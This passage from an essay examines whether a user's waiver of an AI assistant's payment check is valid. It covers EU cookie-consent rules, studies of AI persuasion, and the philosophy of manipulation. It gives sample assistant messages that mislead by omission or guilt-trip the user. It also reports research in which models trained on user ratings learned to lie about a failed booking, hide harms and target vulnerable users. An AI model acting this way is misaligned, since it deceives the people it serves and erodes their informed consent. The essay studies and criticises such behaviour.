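Schöttle and Calabro doubt that the last rule has much practical value for people who accept, because a company with permission has little reason to ask for it again. The rule also preserves the imbalance between the two answers, since a refusal protects the user for six months, while an acceptance may last much longer unless she withdraws it. The acceptance is not permanent, because the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. But the user has to remember to withdraw it, while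 a company that was refused will ask again when the six months end.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU agreed on its position, which cut the waiting period to four months. *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (PPC Land) describes a Council text from the summer that still set it at six. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany considered three months long enough and wanted exceptions that would let websites ask again even sooner. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

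The 5 per cent example shows roughly how much difference a few months between requests makes. The table assumes that a website asks a person on her first visit and then again as soon as the rule allows, for five years or until she agrees.

| Wait after a refusal | Most requests in five years | Chance of at least one "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (Commission) | 10 | 40% |
| Four months (Council) | 15 | 54% |
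| Three months (Germany) | 20 | 64% |
| One week (for comparison) | 260 | Over 99.9% |

Any of the three proposals would protect people who usually refuse far better than allowing weekly requests. The choice between them still matters, because under the Council's version a persistent website would have better than even odds of eventually getting a "yes". A waiting period could also change the moral argument about attrition. If the law lets a company ask only three times a year, a company that asks every week is applying pressure it has no right to apply.

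The limit has two weaknesses, however. First, it applies to requests for "the same purpose", and Schöttle and Calabro point out that it is unclear how courts would interpret this for services with several functions. A website might ask about advertising in January and about "personalised offers" in February. Second, websites normally record a refusal in a cookie, so the banner returns if the user deletes her cookies. The people most careful to delete cookies may therefore face the most requests, whatever the waiting period.

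### The browser signal

The Commission also proposed a way to make one refusal count on many websites. People would set their preference in the browser, which would automatically send it to each website, and websites would have to respect it. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the proposal gave large browser makers four years to start offering the signal. It exempted media companies because the Commission accepted that they depend on advertising.

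The Council's waiting period applies to each website separately, so someone who uses 100 websites could still receive 300 requests a year. If she has a 5 per cent chance of accepting each request, about 14 of the websites would have her permission by the end of the year. A signal set in her browser would let her refuse all the requests at once, at a time she chooses, when she is thinking about privacy rather than trying to read a page.

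The Council removed the signal. Rudl reports that Germany and France had opposed it and warned of harm to the European economy. Publishers and broadcasters objected to the signal and to the limits on asking again. In Agence Europe's *European media associations call for changes to consent model*, they call the restrictions "disproportionate and unworkable" because they would stop media companies from asking effectively for the consent that their funding depends on.

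The privacy group noyb blames lobbying by Google and the tracking industry, which it believes wants to keep banners because they let companies manipulate people's choices. It also disputes that a signal would shut down online advertising, since users could still give permission to particular websites. The group is campaigning for the signal, so its account of its opponents' motives calls for some caution. But the publishers' objection partly supports its point about effects. If a company's revenue depends on asking again, some of that revenue presumably comes from people who have already refused.

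Privacy supporters disagree on some details. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, accepts that seeking "more durable expressions of refusal" is legitimate, but wants the rules to stay in the EU's existing ePrivacy law rather than move to the GDPR. The Council kept them there, but without the signal. It also extended the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a website's audience under certain conditions. This would remove some banners and reduce fatigue, but people would lose the chance to refuse those uses.

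The European Parliament could still restore the signal, and 19 organisations have asked it to (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, but its political groups were still far apart in October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until Parliament has a position (Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* gives no date for a vote).

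Under the Council's version, member states would then have 24 months to put the cookie rules into national law. Even if the two sides reached a deal in 2027, the waiting period might not apply everywhere until 2029. It would not stop Mara's assistant from asking her every evening to switch off a payment check, because it covers only the storage and reading of information on people's devices.

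## When an assistant talks a user into a waiver

A cookie banner shows everyone the same text, but an assistant can respond when a user hesitates. If Mara says she is worried about forged invoices, her assistant can tell her that they are rare, and if that doesn't convince her, it can try another argument.

Mara also depends on the assistant for information about the risk. Her only easy way to find out how often it pays forged or duplicate invoices is to ask it, and it is also the one requesting permission to take that risk. Patients depend on their surgeons in a similar way, but they can get a second opinion.

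### Three versions of the same case

Persuasion alone does not threaten consent. If a friend convinces you with good reasons to lend him your car, he may drive it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them instead. This distinction leaves out guilt trips and nagging, but asking whether the listener could inspect the reasons is useful for any conversation.

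Suppose Mara spent three minutes this week confirming six bills. Her assistant could argue in three ways for switching off the check.

| Version | What the assistant tells Mara |
|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | "All six bills this week were correct, and confirming them took you three minutes. Without the check, I will pay bills of any size without asking. I sometimes miss forged invoices, and you might not get the money back. You could also raise the limit to 300 euros." |
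| Accurate but selective | "All six bills this week were correct, and confirming them took you three minutes. Without the check, I will pay every bill, whatever the amount, and you won't have to do anything." |
| Emotional | "I have paid every bill correctly, and you still check my work. It hurts that you don't trust me." |

The first message does not invalidate Mara's consent. It meets even Dougherty's demanding standard, because it mentions the main risk and the alternative. The provider may profit if she agrees, and the message may be very persuasive, but neither gives her grounds for complaint if she has what she needs to judge the case for herself.

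Every sentence of the second message is true, and Mara would understand what she was permitting, but the message omits a danger. A provider that knows its assistant misses forged invoices and doesn't tell her is like Millum and Bromwich's researcher who kept quiet about risk C. Mara's consent is invalid if hearing about the danger would have changed her answer.

Conversation makes such an omission harder to excuse. A banner's designer has to guess what users care about, but Mara can tell the assistant. If she mentioned forged invoices on Tuesday, the provider can hardly claim on Friday that it had no reason to think they were relevant. Her questions also change what a true sentence conveys. "All six bills this week were correct" is harmless on its own, but as an answer to "Is there any risk?" it suggests that there is none.

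The third message is objectionable because it makes Mara feel guilty about confirming large bills, which is what she and the provider agreed on. A warning that a forged invoice could take next month's rent would also appeal to emotion, but the fear would fit the danger. Mandava and Millum would probably call the third message motivational manipulation and still regard her waiver as valid, because she could put up with the assistant's show of disappointment and keep the check.

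That verdict fits a human better than a machine. The physician who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug may be telling the truth. If the assistant has no feelings to hurt, and Mara agrees only to spare them, she has agreed because of a falsehood. Her waiver is then invalid for the same reason as one that rests on a lie about forged invoices. People disagree about whether AI systems could have feelings, but that uncertainty does not excuse a provider that built an assistant to say it would be hurt when the provider had no reason to believe this.

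### When someone simply asks

People often agree to intrusive requests without hearing any argument. Sommers and Bohns (2019) tested this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* with students who came to a university laboratory. An experimenter in ordinary clothes asked each student to unlock their phone and hand it over, explaining only that the experimenter needed to take it out of the room "to check for some things". Of 103 students, 100 complied, more than half of them without hesitation. Of another 100 students who only imagined the request, 27.6 per cent thought they would hand over their phone, and 14.1 per cent thought a reasonable person would.

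The students who faced the request also felt less free to refuse than the others expected to feel (3.3 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale). The same misjudgement appears outside the laboratory. Police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars during six months of 2006, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns asked people to estimate the share who agreed, the average answer was 65 per cent. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) found that people underestimated compliance across different types of search, consequences and samples.

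In a second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Most of them believed it, but 83 per cent still handed over their phones, compared with 90 per cent of those who were not told this. Only 105 students faced the request, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons rather than because they lack information.

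The phone experiment is closer to a waiver than most research on persuasion, because the students gave up real control over who could see their messages and photos. Mandava and Millum's test is whether a person had a reasonable alternative, and the students plainly did. But a reader of Mara's transcript who concludes that she must have felt free to refuse is making the kind of judgement that people in these experiments got wrong.

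Whether people comply as readily with a machine's request as with a person's depends on why they comply. One explanation is that refusing seems to accuse the other person of being untrustworthy, which embarrasses both. If so, people should find it easier to refuse an assistant, since nobody is there to take offence. Bohns's earlier research is consistent with this, as people were less likely to agree to requests that arrived by flyer or email than to requests made face to face. People may also comply out of obedience to authority, in which case an assistant's influence would depend on whether users regard it as an authority on their finances.

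People may also comply automatically, as they do with many familiar requests. If so, a machine might get them to agree nearly as often as a person would. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code may have done this, although nobody was asking them for a personal favour. A friendly manner could also restore some of the social pressure. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users respond socially and emotionally to person-like conversational systems, in ways a designer can exploit. The 97 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many users would agree to a bare request from an assistant, and the true figure is probably lower.

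### AI systems against expert persuaders

An assistant that argues for its request has a clear advantage over most human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was human. The table gives the change in agreement, in points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

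| Human persuaders | Change they produced | Additional change from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human debaters included four world champions, chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring a change from "no" to "yes", but participants who said they supported a policy gave nothing up and gave nobody permission to do anything.

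The advantage came largely from speed. The AI systems replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones.

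This complicates the first version of Mara's case. If her assistant gave her 37 true and relevant facts in a quarter of an hour, she was free to inspect each one but may not have had time. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that long, rapid messages may have given participants less opportunity to evaluate the claims, but they also report evidence against this explanation. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, whereas the AI systems' effects lasted at least as well as those of human persuaders.

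Opinions are also an unreliable guide to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. They therefore measured donations in their last experiment. Participants talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

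Much of the model's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the model than with the fundraisers, and this figure is more relevant to a choice like Mara's, where the check is either on or off. The stakes were also tiny, and participants were giving from a bonus they had just received. Someone who gives away 50 pence of a bonus might be much harder to persuade about her bank account.

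When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. A standing waiver, however, stays in force until the user cancels it. Suppose 20 out of 100 users would choose to switch off the check, and a conversation raises this to 33. If their support fades as the opinions did, about 22 would still choose it ten months later, but the check would be off for all 33 unless they had remembered to restore it. The other 11 might have given valid waivers at the time, but the setting would no longer reflect what they want.

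### True claims and false ones

Evidence and reasoned argument, the means of rational persuasion, seem to be the most persuasive part of these conversations. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI system discussed conspiracy theories with people to weaken their belief. When the system gave facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. The effect was much weaker when the system had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Telling people beforehand that the system would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect, so telling Mara that the assistant will try to get her to drop the check might not make her much harder to convince.

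But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship with whether participants thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Mara is therefore unlikely to notice if her assistant exaggerates its record, and she can't reject a reason for being false without some sign that it is.

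In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system that was free to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The system could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the system as more informative than those who heard the case against it, and reported more trust in AI. Instructing the system to give only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

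A rule against false statements would protect Mara less well than it protects someone being persuaded of a conspiracy theory. Few true facts support a typical conspiracy theory, so a system that must be accurate has little evidence to offer for it. But an assistant could cite plenty of true facts in favor of switching off Mara's check, such as the six correct bills and the three minutes she spent on them, so it could send the selective message without breaking the rule.

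### What the exchange itself adds

The evidence is mixed on whether an assistant that adapts to each user is far more persuasive than a fixed message. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of persuasive AI on political topics. All four changed people's attitudes, but neither tailoring the message nor letting people interact with the system had much more effect than a single generic message. Tailoring might matter more in Mara's case, because her assistant has access to her bills, her habits and the worries she has mentioned, which is probably more than a political message can draw on. Even if it does not, what she tells the assistant still affects what the provider has to disclose.

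People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they cannot change. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also reports that people are more open to an opposing political message if they think AI wrote it.

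People can discover what is wrong with an argument by arguing back. If Mara doesn't bother to argue, she may never notice that six bills are a small sample. Her consent would still be valid, as it would be if she had skipped a short notice, but the provider would have less reason to treat it as a considered answer to the objections.

### Open arguments and hidden ones

Mara's assistant could push her to drop the check without openly arguing for it, by mentioning how smoothly automatic payments work whenever she talks about her bills. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary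 chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

If manipulation means hidden influence, only the covert chatbot was manipulative, and it had almost no effect. The size of an effect is therefore a poor guide to whether consent is valid. An open, honest argument may persuade many users without wronging any of them, and even a single user swayed by a hidden one may have grounds for complaint.

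Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power of AI in studies has not carried over to the real world. Neither point offers Mara much reassurance, because her assistant has to contact her about every large bill. Each bill gives the assistant an occasion to start the kind of conversation that persuades people, and gives Mara a practical reason to reply.

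### Advice and purchases

Views on economic policy are very different from decisions about one's own money. Research on advice and shopping is closer to such decisions, although none of the following experiments asked people to give up a protection. Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise a British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which 6,474 people had a single twenty-minute conversation with a chatbot about their health, career or relationships. Up to 79 per cent followed its advice, and more than 60 per cent followed its high-stakes recommendations. According to the trial's title, the advice did not improve their well-being.

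People who follow advice are not always steered by it, since some may have intended to do the same thing anyway. But if Mara asks her assistant whether she should switch off the check, she may give its answer as much weight as she would give a disinterested one, so an assistant with a stake in the answer has more to disclose.

In a shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than one in four participants noticed that the assistant was promoting certain products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect. Noticing may not be enough to protect people, since participants in an experiment by Werner and colleagues who correctly recognised the steering still frequently chose the promoted option. A person steered into a purchase loses some money once, but a person steered into a waiver can't know in advance how large her losses could be or when they might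 come.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment includes a case much like the selective message. A chatbot helped people plan a trip to Paris and described one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and another in one plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings on Google. Half of the 30 control participants chose it, compared with 13 per cent of a group warned during the conversation. No group read an even-handed description, so the experiment does not show exactly how many choices the slanted one changed.

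Those participants could follow a link to each hotel's listing and compare the ratings and prices themselves, but Mara has no similar way to check her assistant's record on forged invoices.

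## Steering that nobody intended

Mara's provider could show her a message that mentions six correct bills and leaves out forged invoices without anyone there intending to mislead her. Companies often test several messages and keep whichever gets the most acceptances, and AI developers train models partly on what users approve of. Either process can favour a misleading message.

### How a misleading message gets selected

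Suppose users complain about having to confirm bills. A product team asks a language model for 20 versions of a message asking users to turn off the confirmation step, sends each version to a few thousand users, and keeps the one that the most people accept. A version that mentions forged invoices gives users a reason to refuse, so it will probably lose to one that doesn't. The team counts acceptances but doesn't measure whether users understood the risk. It also has its results within days, while a forged invoice might not arrive for months.

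Training can have the same effect without anyone comparing messages. An AI model varies its wording from one conversation to the next, and if the developer repeatedly adjusts it to make approved replies more likely, the wordings that users accept become more common. Suppose Mara's assistant starts by sending the complete message 90 per cent of the time and the selective one 10 per cent of the time. Users accept the complete message 20 per cent of the time and the selective one 30 per cent of the time. If each message becomes more common in proportion to its acceptance rate, the ratio of selective to complete messages grows by half in every round of training. After *n* rounds, it is:

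(1/9) × 1.5ⁿ

The selective message makes up 14 per cent of the total after one round, 56 per cent after six and 87 per cent after ten. Meanwhile, the overall acceptance rate rises from 21 to 29 per cent, which the provider might take as a sign that users like the feature.

Real training is messier, and a developer can penalise replies that leave out a known risk. The example also assumes that honesty makes users less likely to accept. If users trusted the assistant more for mentioning forged invoices, and agreed more often as a result, the same process would favour the complete message.

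### Training on user approval

The best-known failure of this kind involved sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to please users or agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, had begun to validate harmful or delusional statements. OpenAI later explained that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The update had also done well in small trials with users.

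A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown in simulations that such training could teach a model to deceive or manipulate users. They took a small language model that already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

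In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, and the assistant learned to leave out the bad consequences. This is the closest match to Mara's selective message, but Williams and colleagues accept that the set-up was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

The assistant could also learn to treat users differently. In simulated therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of users easy to influence. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Mara's assistant might similarly learn to say it feels hurt only to users who apologise a lot. If 2 per cent of conversations contained this tactic, an auditor who read 100 at random would find two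 on average, but would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A provider that filtered out every appeal to Mara's guilt might therefore still send her messages that mislead by omission.

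These results come from simulated users and a model that is now old, so they show what can happen, not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Where people's beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophantic agreement, and the assistant rarely made things up.

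Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion than to conversations in general. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values (often because they said they regretted it), but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. A user who doesn't know she has been misled has no reason to complain, so Mara might give the selective message a thumbs-up too.

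The ratings do not show whether users would have preferred a different reply. Many of these users were also looking for agreement, whereas Mara's assistant raises the subject itself. Still, the ratings suggest that training on approval could reward distortion. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and which developers can use to train an assistant. The model was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes scored the reply with more potential to distort higher than the alternative.

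### Models with a goal and no instructions to manipulate

A provider might tell its assistant to get more users to switch off the check, without telling it how. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google has since replaced, behaves when given that sort of goal. Their nine experiments on public policy, finance and health involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read slanted information cards. Others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money in a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group, while for another they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

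An automated check of the public policy conversations covered eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. At the lower rate, a conversation with five replies would have a 37 per cent chance of containing at least one tactic if the tactics were spread evenly. They probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

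The researchers chose the hidden goal, so the steering was planned and the 8.8 per cent measures only unplanned tactics. The figure is therefore relevant to a provider that sets an acceptance target and leaves the wording to the assistant.

The finance experiments are the closest to Mara's case. Participants who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to change their minds about which fund should get more of the money, and to stake a small bonus on their strategy. Telling the model to manipulate made no significant difference to either measure. In the health experiments, the model given only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. Across the experiments, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how persuasive the model was, so counting such tactics in Mara's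 transcript would be a poor way to find out whether they changed her answer.

Providers are unlikely to learn of the problem from users' complaints either. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants flagged only 4 per cent of sycophantic replies, although they followed the chatbot's steering 77 per cent of the time when it was sycophantic, more than with any other dark pattern. The researchers scripted this behaviour, so these figures do not show how often current models flatter people.

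### Does manipulation require intent?

Whether the product team manipulated Mara depends partly on whether manipulation can be unintentional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, including about the role of intent.

The philosopher Marcia Baron imagines someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but insists that they didn't mean to and hadn't realised they were doing it. Jongepier and Klenk explain that the apology sounds strange because manipulation seems to be intentional. Another argument is that manipulators seem open to blame or praise, which people usually reserve for those who can form intentions. On this view, software can be a manipulator's tool, but Mara was manipulated only if one of the people behind it manipulated her.

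Philosophers who require intent disagree about what the manipulator must intend. In Noggle's 1996 account, the manipulator must intend to produce a faulty belief, desire or emotion, and the product team had no such aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about the means, even if the manipulator is unaware of having this aim. Her account could cover a team that wanted more acceptances and never asked why the winning message worked.

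Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. Those who think manipulation requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates anyone.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method used shows her any reason to do so. Klenk's example is an app that sends people reminders to meditate. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have chosen them even if they showed people no reason to meditate, perhaps because they keep people using the app. Mara's product team would have kept the winning message whether or not it showed her a reason to switch off the check, so on this account the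 team manipulated her.

This version still requires an aim, though the aim need not be to mislead. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if nobody intended it. Klenk also replaces the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because a manipulator may plan very carefully. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies the idea to AI-generated designs. The "winning" design may contain dark patterns, and someone who uses it without caring about the quality of its influence may still act manipulatively. On the functional account, Mara's assistant could manipulate her even if its wording came entirely from training.

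One objection is that this covers far too much. If the complete message had won the test, the team would have kept it for the same reason, so it would be manipulative too, even though it tells Mara about the risk and the alternative. Klenk accepts results like this, but replies that manipulation is not always wrong. He discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because they will win the election, and he agrees that much ordinary selling would count as manipulation.

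That reply makes the account less useful for judging consent. If a message gives Mara everything she needs to decide, the team's reasons for choosing it hardly seem enough to invalidate her waiver. Klenk himself says it remains a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly. The account is more useful as a warning that when a team selects a message purely for how many users accept, it will reveal good reasons only by luck, so somebody ought to check it.

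The team's ignorance may also be temporary. Once someone notices that the winning message leaves out forged invoices, keeping it is a deliberate choice. People who think manipulation requires intent would then have a much stronger case against the provider than on the day of the test.

### Mistakes without a manipulator

Even if nobody manipulated Mara, her consent may have failed. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes manipulating someone from being manipulated, and argues that a person is manipulated if an injustice explains what she believes or does. If Iago had been an android, Othello would have been manipulated just as much. But if a bad dream had convinced Othello that his wife was unfaithful, he would have been wrong without being manipulated. Such a mistake may matter for consent whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

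Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that an operation damages a nerve in one case in 1,000. The true figure is one in 20, and the patient would have refused if she had known. The surgeon might be lying or repeating a misprint in the hospital's leaflet. Either way, the patient forms the same false belief and runs the same risk. If the lie invalidates her consent because it leaves her ignorant of a major risk, the misprint must invalidate it too. A surgeon who trusted the leaflet deserves less blame, but the patient still lacked the information.

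Bromwich and Millum can resist this argument. On their account, the patient's consent could be valid, because a surgeon who believes the leaflet does not gain a liar's control over the patient's decision. Dougherty's view that valid consent requires some grasp of the major risks supports the opposite conclusion. The case also differs from that of the antique skis, in which neither person said anything false. The surgeon gave the patient a false figure to rely on, and it seems unfair to hold the patient to an agreement that rested on it.

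The usual objection is that if honest mistakes invalidated consent, hardly any consent would be valid. Everyone who agrees to something is ignorant or mistaken about part of it, and often some fact would have changed their mind. Patients would rarely have validly consented to their operations, and nobody could safely rely on a "yes".

Defenders of the argument can reply that only some mistakes invalidate consent. Requiring that the mistake changed the person's decision is not enough to answer the objection, which is about mistakes that did. A stricter test would also require the mistake to be about a major risk or an important alternative, as Dougherty's standard suggests. A patient's consent would then remain valid even if she would have refused the operation had she known that her surgeon supports a rival football team. Defenders could also require that the party asking for consent caused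 the mistake or could easily have corrected it. The misprint meets all these conditions, but most of the false beliefs people have when they make everyday agreements do not.

The thresholds leave borderline cases. If the leaflet had given the risk as one in 25 instead of one in 20, it would be hard to say whether the mistake was large enough, even for a patient who would have refused at the true figure. Chwang's argument about framing suggests one way to decide, which is to tolerate only smaller errors when more is at stake.

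Mara's waiver fails on these thresholds if she would have kept the check had she known that the assistant misses forged invoices. Forged invoices are a major risk, and the provider could easily have mentioned them. Her waiver may fail even on Bromwich and Millum's account. The product team may not have known about the problem, but the provider's fraud department may have. If the department did know, and the provider as a whole is the party asking for consent, then the provider withheld a risk it knew about. The two accounts give different answers only if nobody at the company knew.

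### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

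The words "or the effect" matter for Mara because they mean a provider can break the rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban also don't require such an aim. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply, since nobody designed the winning message to manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that people can attribute an intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions or its foreseeable effects. After the experiments by Williams and colleagues and OpenAI's withdrawn update, a provider that trains its assistant on acceptances can foresee that the assistant may learn to leave out risks.

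The provider's own test could help show that the message changed people's decisions. If 30 per cent of users accept the selective message and 20 per cent accept the complete one, at least a third of those who accepted the selective message would not have accepted the complete one. The test does not show that Mara was one of them, but it is better evidence that the message distorted the behaviour of a group, which Article 5 also covers.

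The harm threshold is harder to meet. The Act's recitals mention serious effects on people's financial interests, so a forged invoice for 9,000 euros might qualify, but a duplicate bill for 120 euros almost certainly would not. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects below this threshold, partly because it would be unethical to seriously harm participants, and partly because small harms to individuals can add up across a society. If 1,000 users each paid a 120-euro bill twice, together they would lose 120,000 euros, but it is unclear whether this would count as significant harm when no single user lost much.

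A waiver can therefore be invalid even if the provider has not broken Article 5. If the switch let the assistant pay only bills of up to 150 euros without asking, the selective message would be unlikely to cause Mara significant harm. But she would still have agreed without knowing about a risk that would have made her refuse.

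## Whether a steered waiver releases the assistant from its duty

Suppose Mara switched off her check after reading the message that didn't mention forged invoices, and a 400-euro bill arrives the next morning. The assistant may pay the bill without asking her only if her waiver released it from its duty.

### Arguments against release

The switch lets Mara's assistant pay large bills, but the assistant has permission to do so only if her waiver is valid. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, describes a similar case in which a gunman makes someone hand over a bicycle. The gunman has the bicycle but no right to use it, and the owner keeps every right he had before.

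The innocence of the person who receives consent does not seem to make invalid consent valid. In *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (2020), Dougherty imagines that Leo emails a new flatmate, Ally, asking to borrow a bread machine. Ally replies that refusing a similar request once led to bullying, agrees only to avoid more bullying, and leaves for a retreat where Leo cannot reach Ally. Leo did nothing to cause this fear and cannot correct it, but Dougherty thinks Leo still lacks valid consent. Consent matters because it expresses a person's free will, and Leo's good behaviour does not make Ally's choice any freer. Not knowing about the fear would have excused Leo from blame, but it would not have made the consent valid.

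Dougherty's argument covers only people who consent to avoid a wrongful penalty, and he sets aside pressure that overwhelms or exhausts someone. But if the innocence of the person receiving consent cannot make it valid when it is given out of fear, it is hard to see why it would do so when consent is given in ignorance of a major risk. Dougherty admits that his view is hard on people who act in good faith. It also seems stricter than his earlier verdict on the woman who asks a bystander to smash her teapot, since she too consents only to avoid a wrongful penalty.

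Dougherty discusses a narrower view, from David Owens, that consent is invalid when the person who receives it wronged the person who gave it in order to get it. On this view, if a caller posing as Mara's bank frightened her into switching off the check, her provider could still rely on the waiver because the provider did nothing wrong. It could not rely on a waiver it obtained by misleading her.

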